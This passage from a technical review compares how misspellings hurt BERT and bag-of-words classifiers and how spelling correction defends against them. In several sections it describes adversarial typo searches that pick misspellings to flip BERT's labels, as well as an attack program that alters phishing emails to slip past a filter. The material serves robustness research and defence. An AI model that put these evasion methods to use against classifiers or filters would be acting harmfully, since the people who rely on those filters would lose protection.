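BERT lost about twice as much as the whole-word network by either measure, going from 11 points ahead to 13 behind. The edited reviews were still readable. People judged that 48 of 50 altered and misclassified reviews had kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

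Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by the number of different inputs that the program can create. The whole-word network receives the same "unknown" symbol for nearly every misspelling of "beautiful". If it still gets the label right, trying more misspellings of that word is pointless, unless one of them happens to be another word on the list. BERT receives a different sequence of pieces for each misspelling, so the program can keep trying until it finds one that makes BERT choose the wrong label.

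The results for each kind of edit support this explanation. In "beautiful", the program can make only 6 swaps and 7 deletions, but about 30 neighbouring-key substitutions and about 200 insertions.

| Kind of edit (one per sentence) | BERT | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Deletion | 59.2% | 63.7% |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3% | 60.2% |
| Insertion | 46.2% | 60.0% |

With swaps alone, the two classifiers perform equally well. The more typos the program can choose from, the more BERT's performance drops, while the whole-word network's hardly changes. Insertions are the clearest example. They did the least harm to BERT of any kind of typo in experiments by Sun and colleagues, so their main danger in this test seems to be that there are so many to choose from.

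Pruthi and colleagues call the underlying quantity sensitivity, which is the share of possible misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs:

sensitivity = average over sentences s of u(V(W(s₁)), …, V(W(sₙ))) / n

Here s₁ to sₙ are the n misspelled versions of a sentence, W is an optional spelling corrector, V converts the text into the classifier's input, such as a list of word numbers or word pieces, and u counts the distinct results. If none of the roughly 200 insertions in "beautiful" produces a listed word, a whole-word model receives the same input for all of them, so its sensitivity for that word is about 1/200, or 0.5%. BERT's sensitivity is close to 100%, because its word pieces together spell out the string, so different misspellings produce different inputs.

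The published values are lower because Pruthi and colleagues measured them with a corrector in place. The corrector repaired many misspellings and passed words it didn't recognise to the classifier unchanged. Across all kinds of edit, sensitivity was 11.3% for whole-word classifiers and 30.3% for classifiers that read word pieces or letters. For insertions alone, the values were 0.8% and 19.2%.

High sensitivity is a serious weakness when someone is searching for a harmful error, but it need not matter for accidental ones. If every distinct misspelled input has a 1% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, a person who makes one typo changes the label 1% of the time with either classifier. A program that can try 200 distinct inputs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, while one that can produce only a single distinct input succeeds 1% of the time. Two classifiers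 that are equally robust to ordinary typos can therefore get very different scores in a worst-case test.

Unlike a TF-IDF classifier, the whole-word network takes word order into account, and its "unknown" symbol has a learned vector that can change how the network processes the rest of the sentence. A TF-IDF classifier usually drops the unknown word and scores the text on the remaining words. Both treat all unlisted misspellings alike, so the argument about sensitivity applies to both, but a TF-IDF classifier may not show the same 20.6-point loss.

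### Typos chosen against BERT

Sun and colleagues tested BERT and two recurrent network classifiers on the same misspelled review sentences. Both recurrent networks used GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and one also used vectors for character n-grams.

| Maximum typos per sentence | BERT | GloVe | GloVe and character n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
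| 2 | 62.3% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 75.8% | 76.4% |

With one typo, BERT lost 22.6 points and the GloVe network lost 6.4. All three classifiers were tested on the same errors, but the program had picked those errors to mislead BERT. One would therefore expect the GloVe networks to lose less even if they were no more robust than BERT. Testing BERT on typos chosen to mislead the GloVe network would show how much of the gap comes from the selection, but Sun and colleagues did not run that experiment.

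The paper concludes that character information makes a model more robust. Its table offers little support for this, since character n-grams added 0.3 points on clean text and between 0.1 and 0.8 points on misspelled text.

Without typos, BERT led the GloVe network by 7.5 points. When the program put the typo in a randomly chosen word, BERT still scored 86.1%, slightly more than the GloVe network scored without typos, and truly random typos do less harm. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* reports a loss of a little under half a point for each 1% of words misspelled. At that rate, about 16% of the words would need typos to cancel BERT's lead, even if the GloVe network lost nothing. A TF-IDF classifier uses neither word order nor pretrained vectors, so it would probably start at least as far behind BERT on this task as the GloVe network does.

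### Random errors in the same texts

BERT's disadvantage largely disappears when the errors are random rather than selected. In *On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections*, Sankar, Ravi and Kozareva (2019) randomly deleted, inserted and swapped letters inside words. They tested BERT, a small network designed for phones called SGNN, and two recurrent networks that differed only in whether they took whole words or word pieces as input. The table shows the loss in points, averaged over five runs.

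| Task | Average length | BERT | Word pieces | Whole words | SGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of a remark in a meeting | 8 words | 8.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 |
| Purpose of an air-travel query | 11 words | 15.6 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Topic of a Yahoo question | 108 words | 9.1 | 11.3 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Rating of an Amazon review | 92 words | 12.9 | 9.5 | 8.9 | not tested |

On average, BERT lost 11.4 points and the whole-word network lost 12.4. BERT did clearly better on the meeting remarks and somewhat worse on the Amazon reviews, and the two were almost level on the other tasks. Repeated runs varied by several points, so the experiment doesn't show that either model is more robust. However, the two-to-one ratio in the worst-case test didn't hold for random errors.

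The error rate in Sankar and colleagues' main comparison was probably 40% of words, not the 20% they report. In a second, more detailed set of results, the whole-word network scores 92.04% on clean air-travel queries, 83.55% at an error rate of 20% and 75.81% at 40%. The drop at 40% is therefore 16.23 points, the same as in the main comparison. Of the five other drops that appear in both sets of results, four also match exactly and the fifth differs by 0.04 points. If the BERT figures also come from tests at 40%, BERT lost between 0.2 and 0.4 points for each 1% of words misspelled, slightly less than in most of the other tests of BERT.

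SGNN is the closest thing to a bag-of-words model in this comparison. It collects a text's n-grams, compresses them into a fixed-length row of 1,120 ones and zeros, and passes that row to a small neural network. A typo changes only a few of the n-grams, and Sankar and colleagues find that it changes correspondingly few of the ones and zeros. SGNN lost much less accuracy than BERT and must also have finished ahead of it on the air-travel queries. The study doesn't give BERT's clean accuracy, but BERT lost 15.6 points on those queries, so it could have scored at most 84.4%, while SGNN scored 90.7%. On the meeting remarks, BERT lost only 8.3 points, so it could have finished above SGNN's 85.3%.

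The detailed results also compare the same network using whole words and word pieces, on three datasets at error rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The whole-word version lost less performance in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were the meeting remarks at 40% and 60%.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on four classification datasets covering news topics, product and business reviews, and requests to a voice assistant. They varied only how each network received the text: as whole words, as pieces from either of two subword tokenisers, or in other formats, including one of their own. They then misspelled a growing share of the test words. The whole-word networks withstood random typos better than the subword networks and scored slightly higher on clean text, averaging 87.1% against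 85.8% and 84.4% for the two subword tokenisers.

Bursztein and colleagues repeated the test on news articles, using 109,000 recorded human misspellings of 17,000 common English words, and saw similar trends. They report that their own format stood out once more than 30% of the words were misspelled, a rate that ordinary writing doesn't reach.

In their worst-case test, they ran three attack programs on a small transformer that sorted news articles into four topics. Accuracy fell by 57 points with whole words and by 62 and 64 points with the two subword tokenisers. That gap of 5 to 7 points is much smaller than the 24 points between BERT and the whole-word recurrent network in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues. This suggests that subword tokenisation accounts for only part of BERT's trouble there, although the two experiments used different attack programs and texts.

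These results need not conflict with those of Wegmann and colleagues, whose BERT models lost more accuracy as their lists of pieces grew, even though a list of whole words would seem to be the extreme case. A subword model with a long list still splits a misspelled word into pieces, which may be misleading, whereas a whole-word model receives only an "unknown" symbol. A model with a very short list gets mostly single letters, many of which survive the typo. Lists of the usual size may combine the drawbacks of both approaches, because a typo replaces the familiar piece with false ones.

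The networks Bursztein and colleagues used for this comparison were not pretrained, so they lacked BERT's main strength. In the random-error test by Sankar and colleagues, BERT lost less performance than the word-piece network on three of the four tasks. Pretraining may therefore offset some of the harm from splitting words into pieces, though the two models also differ in size and architecture.

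### Setting the 2007 results beside those of 2020

Many comparisons of the two kinds of classifier combine results from separate studies. Agarwal and colleagues found that a bag-of-words model performed hardly any worse when 40% of the words were misspelled, and Kumar and colleagues found that BERT performed much worse when 10% of the characters were wrong. The two tests were about equally severe, because changing 10% of characters misspells about 41% of five-letter words. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* allows a second comparison, for classifiers trained on clean text.

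| Classifier and texts | Training text | Words misspelled | Clean score | Misspelled score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, news articles (Agarwal and colleagues) | misspelled too | 40% | 86.2 | 86.4 | +0.2 |
| BERT, review sentences (Kumar and colleagues) | misspelled too | about 41% | 89 | 70 | −19 |
| BERT, full-length reviews (Kumar and colleagues) | misspelled too | about 41% | 93 | 62 | −31 |
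| SVM, news articles (Agarwal and colleagues) | clean | 40% | 86.2 | 85.1 | −1.1 |
| BERT, review sentences (*Beyond Clean Accuracy*) | clean | 40% | 92.3 | 73.5 | −18.8 |

The contrast is striking, but the classifiers were tested on different texts. The Reuters articles repeat their keywords, while a review sentence may have only one opinion word. The full-length reviews are closer to the articles in length, but they are still classified by opinion rather than topic, and BERT's score on them was suspiciously low. The error generators also differed, since character noise affects long words more often, while SpellMess picked words at random. Kumar and colleagues also report F1, while the other two studies report accuracy.

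A researcher could separate the effect of the model from that of the texts by fine-tuning BERT on the Reuters articles with SpellMess errors and training the SVM on the review sentences. The Yahoo questions in the experiment by Sankar and colleagues partly substitute for this test, since they are fairly long and the task is to identify their topic. On these questions, BERT lost 9.1 points and the whole-word network lost 9.3. BERT's loss was about half its loss on the review sentences, at what was probably the same error rate, so much of the contrast between the 2007 and 2020 results seems to come from the texts. The whole-word network lost several times as much on the Yahoo questions as the SVM did on the Reuters articles, so word-based classifiers vary a great deal.

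### Tests that include TF-IDF

Few studies directly compare TF-IDF with BERT on human-like misspellings, and the closest ones fall short of a fair test in important ways. Sperduti and Moreo review the damage to older models and to BERT under separate headings, and most of the experiments they describe cover only one of the two. Horbach and colleagues' study of scoring students' answers used real students' errors, but it appeared in 2017, a year before BERT.

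The most relevant test uses clinical text. In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025) used notes staff wrote during the first 24 hours to predict which of 35,774 intensive-care patients would die. They added errors to between 5% and 20% of the words. Some were misspellings generated by a large language model, and others were missing spaces. They then trained standard classifiers, including logistic regression, on either TF-IDF values or BERT's vectors. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the classifier gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

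TF-IDF did better than BERT's vectors on both the clean notes and the notes with errors. Performance held up while fewer than 10% of the words had errors and declined at higher error rates, though Sarwar and colleagues describe the reduction in AUC as not substantial. Because TF-IDF was already ahead on the clean notes, its lead on the notes with errors doesn't establish that it lost less performance than BERT.

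BERT also had a disadvantage unrelated to spelling. The notes exceeded its input limit, so Sarwar and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the pieces in a patient's notes into one vector and did not fine-tune the model. Averaging thousands of pieces can obscure the few that matter. A fine-tuned BERT that read the notes in sections might have scored better on both clean and misspelled notes.

Some of the added errors were probably harmless to both methods. Sarwar and colleagues removed spaces more often next to punctuation, to imitate notes such as "unwell.Resident wanted". Their TF-IDF program splits text at anything that isn't a letter, and BERT's tokeniser splits at punctuation, so both still separate "unwell" from "Resident". The share of words that changed for the classifiers was therefore lower than the stated 5% to 20%.

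The same study is one of the few to test natural errors. Staff at 26 Australian aged-care homes had typed progress notes in which about 7.5% of the words were misspelled or lacked a space. Sarwar and colleagues used these notes, both as written and after correction by the language model, to predict falls and depression. In a hand-checked sample, the corrections removed about half of the errors. Correction changed the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.004, and TF-IDF again did better than the BERT vectors. For long notes with real errors at this rate, the choice of representation seems to matter more than the spelling.

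One comparison favours BERT. In *Evaluating Sparse and Transformer-based Representations for Chinese Weibo Sentiment Analysis*, Zhao (2026) compared a fine-tuned BERT with a logistic regression trained on TF-IDF values of single characters and character pairs. Both models labelled posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, as positive or negative. With 1,000 training posts, TF-IDF scored 84.4% and BERT 86.4%. After Zhao added noise to 10% of the training posts, TF-IDF scored 84.2% and BERT 87.0%.

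The noise consisted of emojis, repetition and filler phrases in the training posts, so the experiment has little to do with misspellings. The differences were also tiny. With noisy training data, TF-IDF misclassified one more of the 500 test posts and BERT misclassified three fewer. Zhao suggests that light noise may have kept BERT from overfitting to a small training set, but a difference of three posts could easily be chance.

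Zhao's fine-tuning tests are more useful because they help interpret the clinical results. With all 10,000 training posts, BERT scored 91.6% when Zhao fine-tuned the whole network and 68.4% when Zhao trained only the output layer. Since 69% of the test posts were positive, always answering "positive" would have scored slightly higher than 68.4%. Much of TF-IDF's lead on the clinical notes may therefore have come from the way Sarwar and colleagues used BERT.

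The size of BERT's lead on the full Weibo dataset is uncertain. Zhao reports 71.6% for TF-IDF with all the training posts, which is implausibly low given its 84.4% with a tenth of them. In a separate series of runs, TF-IDF rose to 88.0% with 9,000 posts and BERT reached 92.0% with the full set. A lead of about 4 points is more believable than one of 20, and typos could erase it more easily.

### Misspelled search queries

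Search engines can also either match words or compare vectors. BM25, a long-established ranking formula related to TF-IDF, scores a document by the query words it contains. A dense retriever uses a model such as BERT to turn the query and every document into vectors, then retrieves the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) points out that BM25 and TF-IDF can match only shared words. If someone searches for "simptoms of diabetes", BM25 can't use "simptoms" unless a document contains the same misspelling. Bursztein and colleagues cite typo rates of 16% to 19% for search queries.

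Dense retrievers can lose much of their performance when queries contain typos. *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* (2023) tested one on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and text passages. Each query scored 1 if the first relevant passage was at the top of the results, 1/2 if it was second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 if it was lower. The average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.315 after a program reduced the query words to their dictionary forms, a mild change, and 0.170 when the queries contained typos.

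BM25 scores 0.185 on ordinary MS MARCO queries, according to *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), so typos brought the dense retriever slightly below BM25's score on correctly spelled queries. But typos would also lower BM25's score, and it would stay ahead only if it lost less than about 8%. That is unlikely for short queries, where a typo can remove one of only a few useful words. The dense retriever probably lost more points than BM25 would and still ended up level or ahead, but confirming this would require running both on the same misspelled queries.

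The loss also depends on how exact the answer has to be. When TriviaQA's trivia questions contained typos, the dense retriever's success rate within its first 200 results fell only from 86.7% to 83.7%. A misspelled query's vector is often still close to those of the right passages, but not close enough to rank one of them first. Classification is usually more like searching the first 200 results than picking the top one, because the text's vector only has to stay on the right side of the boundary between a few labels.

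## Correcting the spelling before classification

The most direct defence against misspellings is to correct them before the classifier reads the text. A corrector turns "a terible film" into "a terrible film", and an unchanged classifier labels the result. Sperduti and Moreo note that many commercial systems normalise spelling this way, and they consider it sufficient for many of those systems. Developers can train the corrector on unlabelled text and use it with several classifiers. The drawback is that the corrector processes every word, including the great majority that were already spelled correctly.

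### Dictionary lookup and edit distance

The earliest correctors, from the 1960s, looked up each word in a dictionary and replaced any word that wasn't listed with a similar one that was. The usual measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Many programs also count a swap of adjacent letters as one edit. "Beutiful" is one edit from "beautiful", and "nacherly" is five from "naturally".

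A simple spelling corrector generates every string within one edit of the typed word and keeps those that are in the dictionary. For the eight letters of "beutiful", there are 8 deletions, 7 swaps, 200 substitutions and 234 insertions, or 449 strings, including a few duplicates. Allowing a second edit raises the number to about 200,000. Programs therefore often stop at two edits, which covers most typing slips but not sound-alike spellings like "nacherly". A list of known misspellings and their corrections can handle those, but only if they are on the list.

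Edit distance often leaves several candidate corrections tied. For example, "gret" is one edit from "great", "greet", "grey" and "get".

### The noisy-channel rule

The noisy-channel method treats the typed word as an intended word that passed through an unreliable channel, the writer's spelling and typing. It picks the intended word w that is most probable given the typed form. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

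P(w | typed form) = P(typed form | w) × P(w) / P(typed form)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to find the w that maximises P(typed form | w) × P(w). The first factor, the error model, is the chance that someone who means w types this form. The second is how common w is. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works for "gret":

| Candidate | Uses per million words | Error needed | Chance of that error | Product (per million) |
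|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 600 | "a" left out | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| get | 1,500 | "r" added | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
| grey | 40 | "t" typed for "y" | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| greet | 5 | one "e" left out | 0.002 | 0.01 |

"Get" is the most common word and "greet" requires the most likely error, but "great" has the highest product of the two probabilities, about 77% of the total. The program would therefore also choose "great" in "She went to the door to gret her guests", because the rule does not use the neighbouring words.

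### Correctors that use context

A corrector can use context by replacing P(w) with the probability of w given the words around it. "Greet" is rare overall but likely between "to" and "her guests". Context matters even more when the same kind of error could have produced the misspelling from either of two candidates. For example, swapping two adjacent letters turns both "hate" and "heat" into "haet", a misspelling from the hate-speech tests by Röttger and colleagues.

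A program can also use context to catch real-word errors, such as "a gun film" for "a fun film", but it then has to check every word, even those in the dictionary. Suppose people who mean "gun" type it correctly 98% of the time, and people who mean "fun" type "gun" 0.05% of the time. The program should change "gun" to "fun" only if the context makes "fun" at least about 2,000 times as likely as "gun". A lower threshold would catch more errors but would also change more words that the writer meant.

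Neural correctors train on pairs of misspelled and correct text, jointly learning the error model and how to use context. Kurita and colleagues (2019), as described by Sperduti and Moreo, trained a transformer to restore words such as "wrod" from their letters and the surrounding text, then passed the corrected text to a toxic-comment classifier.

### A word recogniser in front of BERT

Pruthi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of spelling correction as a defence. Typos found by their worst-case search roughly halved BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences, so they put a word recogniser in front of the classifier, based on a 2017 design by Sakaguchi and colleagues. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. There are 66 possible characters, so each word becomes a row of 3 × 66 = 198 numbers.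 A small recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position from a list of 10,000.

Swapping two of a word's middle letters doesn't change this input. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same first letter, last letter and middle letters, so the network receives the same numbers for both. Deletions, insertions and wrong letters do change the input, so the network has to learn to undo them. Pruthi and colleagues applied one of the four kinds of edit to each word in 8,544 film reviews and trained the network to output the original words.

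The recogniser can't output a word that isn't on its list. About 5% of the words in the test reviews had never occurred in the training reviews, and for such words the network usually predicts "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling this:

- Pass the typed word on to the classifier unchanged.
- Replace it with a neutral word, such as "a", that is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
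- Ask a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They compared these variants with After the Deadline, the best free spelling checker they found. To measure the word error rate, they misspelled every word of four or more letters, except very common words, and counted the words that were still wrong after correction. The accuracy figures are for BERT. The search program chose its edits to attack the corrector and classifier together.

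| Corrector | Word error rate | Clean text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Every corrector improved BERT's accuracy far more than training it on misspelled examples, which raised accuracy to 47.0% at best. Even with the best corrector, BERT was 15 points below its original accuracy after one edit.

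The variant with the neutral word protected BERT best, although it got more words wrong than the one with a second recogniser. The word error rate counts every wrong word equally, but the search program succeeds with just one misspelling that leads to a wrong label. A second recogniser guesses at every word, so it might turn different misspellings of "downbeat" into "download", "deadbeat" or "downbeat", and the program can try different misspellings until one misleads BERT. The neutral-word variant replaces every misspelling that the recogniser can't identify with the same "a". This removes the word from BERT's input but gives BERT the low sensitivity of a whole-word network. Its sensitivity was 11%, compared with 15% with the second recogniser and 30% when unknown words passed through unchanged.

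Low sensitivity matters much less for accidental typos, so the second recogniser is probably the better choice for them because it recovers more words. It also did slightly better on clean text and against swaps. Against swaps, BERT scored 89.1% with the second recogniser and 88.3% with the neutral word. The recommendation for accidental typos is an inference, because Pruthi and colleagues did not publish BERT's accuracy on randomly placed typos.

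The test also suited the recogniser in some respects. The recogniser had trained on the same four kinds of edit that the search program used, and the program never changed a word's first or last letter, which the recogniser relies on most. Misspelling "hate" as "haet" does change the last letter. "Haet" then has the same first, last and middle letters as "heat", so the recogniser can arrive at "hate" only through the context. The test did not include sound-alike spellings or missing spaces.

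### What correction costs on clean text

With the neutral word "a", BERT's accuracy on correctly spelled reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. The recogniser predicts every word without first checking whether it is misspelled, so a correctly spelled rare word can become "a" as easily as a misspelled word can.

The neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text more in paraphrase detection, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser altered some correctly spelled names, and similar sentences about different people are not paraphrases. When unknown words passed through unchanged, accuracy on clean text stayed at 89.0%. Under one worst-case edit, accuracy was 84.5% with this method, 82.5% with the neutral word and 60.0% with no corrector. The test had only 200 sentence pairs, so the five-point loss on clean text amounts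 to ten pairs.

Whether such a cost is worth paying depends on how many words are misspelled. If the corrector costs c points on clean text and restores a share r of what typos take away, and each 1% of misspelled words costs the classifier b points, then correction pays once the percentage of misspelled words exceeds

c / (b × r)

For BERT on review sentences, *Beyond Clean Accuracy* puts b at a little under half a point. In the worst-case test, the recogniser restored about 50% of the lost accuracy when it left unknown words unchanged, 61% when it passed them to the second recogniser and 66% when it replaced them with the neutral word. With b = 0.5, the three variants would begin to improve accuracy overall at about 2%, 3% and 6% of words misspelled. The highest word rate Kukich reports in ordinary writing is 6%, so the neutral-word variant, the best defence against an attacker, would rarely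 be worth using on ordinary reviews. These thresholds are rough. Random typos may be easier to repair than worst-case ones, which would lower the thresholds, and a half-point difference on clean text could be chance.

### Scanned product labels

Less evidence comes from naturally occurring errors than from deliberately introduced ones. *Evaluating the Impact of OCR Quality on Short Texts Classification Task* (Vitman, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2022) used volunteers' pictures of 6,642 cosmetics. Apple's text-recognition software read the packaging, and the classifiers had to identify which of 73 brands made each product. The corrector compared each word with dictionary words using the similarity score 2M/T, where M is the number of matching letters and T is the total number of letters in both words. It replaced the word if the score was above 0.75. "GARNICR" and "garnier" have six matching letters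 and 14 letters in total, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86, and the corrector writes "garnier".

Correction raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.73 for a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older type of network that looks for short patterns of words, and from 0.73 to 0.75 for BERT, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70 for RoBERTa. The abstract reports the gains as 4% and 2%, meaning percentage points, and leaves RoBERTa out of that sentence.

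Even the gains are weak evidence about ordinary spelling correction, because the corrector's dictionary contained only the names of the 73 brands, which were also the possible answers. Correction raised the number of test texts containing the brand's exact name from 727 to 837, out of 1,329. A developer who sorts complaints or film reviews has no comparable list, because the labels rarely appear in the text.

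Vitman and colleagues got these gains by also retraining the classifiers on corrected text. When they kept the classifiers trained on uncorrected text, as in the two-step design, the CNN improved only from 0.69 to 0.70. RoBERTa fell from 0.76 to 0.58, and BERT fell from 0.73 to either 0.35 or 0.46 (the paper gives both figures). Drops that large are hard to attribute to spelling, because the corrected texts still contained enough information for the CNN to classify them about as well as before. Lowercasing can't be the whole reason either, because a version of BERT that ignores case fell even further, to 0.19. Something else may have gone wrong in the BERT and RoBERTa tests.

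### Phishing emails

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes an email filter, built from classical models, that includes a more realistic corrector with a general dictionary. The corrector, Autocorrect, changes misspelled words by at most two edits. A second program splits words that have run together, such as "apayment" and "travelagency". Kulal and colleagues rejected another corrector, pyspellchecker, because it relied too heavily on word frequency (P(w) in the noisy-channel model) and made unnecessary changes.

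Kulal and colleagues trained the classifiers on older emails and tested them on 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails from later years. Each classifier used either TF-IDF values, GloVe vectors, or vectors from Word2Vec, which learns a word's vector from the words that occur near it. For GloVe and Word2Vec, they averaged the vectors of all the words in an email. The table shows F1 without and with the two correction steps, which they applied to both training and test emails.

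| Classifier | TF-IDF | Word2Vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.0 → 80.0 | 84.1 → 82.9 | 80.1 → 77.3 |
| Support vector machine | 79.9 → 81.2 | 82.4 → 84.1 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| Random forest | 77.4 → 82.7 | 80.6 → 80.6 | 75.5 → 74.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.6 → 71.6 | 81.4 → 77.2 | 64.4 → 73.1 |
| Small neural network | 77.6 → 81.7 | 86.6 → 84.4 | 78.5 → 82.1 |

In Kulal and colleagues' tests, spelling correction improved all five TF-IDF classifiers, by 2.7 points on average. With Word2Vec, it improved only the support vector machine, and the average fell by 1.2 points. The best result, 86.6, came from a classifier without correction. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the models with correction consistently did better.

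One possible reason is that misspellings are themselves evidence of phishing, which correction removes. Kulal and colleagues describe poor spelling as a traditional warning sign in such emails. Their Word2Vec model learned a vector for every word that occurred even once, so it could use misspellings. The TF-IDF models used only the 100 most significant words and phrases, which would exclude nearly all misspellings, so correction would remove little information from them. This explanation fits the pattern but is untested, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of spelling correction from that of word splitting.

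Correction looked much more effective against deliberate attacks. One attack program altered 431 phishing emails so that logistic regression on Word2Vec vectors classified them as legitimate, and after correction the classifier caught 94% of them. But the program apparently searched for edits that would mislead the classifier without considering the corrector. Pruthi and colleagues took the corrector into account in their search, which is a much harder test.

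### Real errors and language models as correctors

The most relevant work on ordinary human errors covers student answers and nursing notes. Sperduti and Moreo report that Riordan and colleagues (2019) corrected the spelling in students' short answers before neural networks scored them, and found that this made the scoring more robust to misspellings. Higgins and Horbach each studied answers from the same competition. A single technical term can decide the score of such a short answer, so correcting misspellings can help more than it would in a news article.

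Recent correctors are often language models. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig released NeuSpell, a toolkit of neural spelling correctors, in 2020, and *LMSpell* (2025) covers pretrained language models used as correctors. Such a model has learned from large amounts of text which words fit a context, so it can distinguish "hate" from "heat" without a separate dictionary or error model. The developer either fine-tunes it on pairs of misspelled and correct sentences or instructs it to correct the spelling. But a model that generates a new sentence can also change words that were spelled correctly, whereas a dictionary program can change only words missing from its dictionary.

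Sarwar and colleagues tested such a corrector directly on real errors in aged-care notes, and it hardly changed the classifiers' performance. A better corrector would probably not have changed much either, because the notes were long and the errors had done little damage.

### When correction does harm

Correct words greatly outnumber misspelled ones, so a corrector that rarely changes a correct word can still add more errors than it removes. In a 1,000-word text with 20 misspellings, a corrector that repairs 80% of them fixes 16 and leaves 4. If it also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct words, it adds about 10 errors, for a total of about 14. If it wrongly changes 2%, it adds about 20, for a total of about 24, which is more than the original 20.

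Spelling correctors mostly miscorrect words missing from their dictionaries, such as names, product names and technical terms. These are often the most informative words for a classifier. In the Reuters articles, the best keywords included "cts", "shr" and "qtr", and a general-purpose checker could easily turn "cts" into "cuts" or "cats". A classifier trained on the original articles would then lose some of its best evidence. Applying the same corrector to the training articles reduces the damage, because a bag-of-words model can learn that "cuts" indicates an earnings report, though it can no longer tell a miscorrected "cts" from an original "cuts". Adding frequent words from the training texts to the dictionary protects the jargon, but it also leaves frequent misspellings like "recieved" uncorrected.

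A dictionary program misses all real-word errors. A corrector that uses context catches some of them, but it also changes some unusual words that the writer intended.

Spelling correction may also change words that are already correct. Sperduti and Moreo cite the linguist Barbara Plank's example of "labor" and "labour", each of which is correct in one country and wrong in another. Changing one to the other is harmless when sorting news by topic, and may help a bag-of-words model by merging two entries on its word list. But it would be a mistake in a classifier that has to identify where a writer comes from. Correction can also erase dialect. Names originally written in another alphabet may have several accepted spellings. Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021) give the example of "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*.

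People also misspell words on purpose. Someone who writes "goooood" is probably more enthusiastic than someone who writes "good". Nguyen and Grieve (2020) studied how well word vectors represent such spellings on Reddit and Twitter. Sperduti and Moreo report that, in this study, even a method that uses no letter information captured some spelling variation, because the variants appeared in similar contexts. It handled lengthened words better than accidental errors, since people use lengthening consistently to mark sentiment. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* also notes that the study's vectors did well on forms like "sooorry", with or without letter information.

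An edit-distance corrector treats words with repeated letters inconsistently. If it is limited to two edits, it changes "gooood", which is two edits from "good", but not "goooood", which is three edits away. Correcting either form helps BERT little, because BERT already handles letters repeated at the end of a word well, and it removes the emphasis.

Al Sharou and colleagues distinguish harmful noise, which developers should remove, from useful noise, which they should keep, and argue that which noise is harmful depends on the task. They tested this with BERT on three sets of tweets, but spelling errors were not among the kinds of noise they tested. Lowercasing the text hurt the detection of offensive language, where people shout in capitals, but helped in classifying sentiment about airlines. Removing all seven kinds of noise they examined, including emojis, hashtags and punctuation, gave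 worse results than removing none. Removing only the harmful kinds gave better results than either, but they had identified those kinds from results on the same test sets, which probably exaggerates the gain.

### What each kind of classifier can regain

A perfect spelling corrector would restore any classifier to its accuracy on clean text. Real correctors sometimes choose the wrong word, and these errors affect BERT-style and bag-of-words models differently.

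In the film review discussed earlier, misspelling "beautiful" as "beutiful" removed the word's weight of +1.2 and lowered a bag-of-words model's score from +0.7 to −0.5. The right correction restores the original score. But a spelling corrector might choose "dutiful", which is two edits away. If that word has a weight of −0.3, the score falls to −0.8, which is worse than leaving the misspelling alone. A bag-of-words model ignores an uncorrected misspelling, but BERT splits it into misleading pieces, so in BERT a wrong correction only replaces one piece of false evidence with another. Correcting a misspelled word can therefore help BERT more than a bag-of-words model, and a wrong correction does less harm.

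The worst-case test by Pruthi and colleagues fits this reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and the whole-word recurrent network on film reviews after one edit. Of the models in that test, the recurrent network is the most similar to a bag-of-words model.

| Corrector | BERT | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| After the Deadline | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 68.0% | 63.2% |
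| Recogniser, second recogniser | 73.0% | 59.6% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 75.0% | 63.2% |

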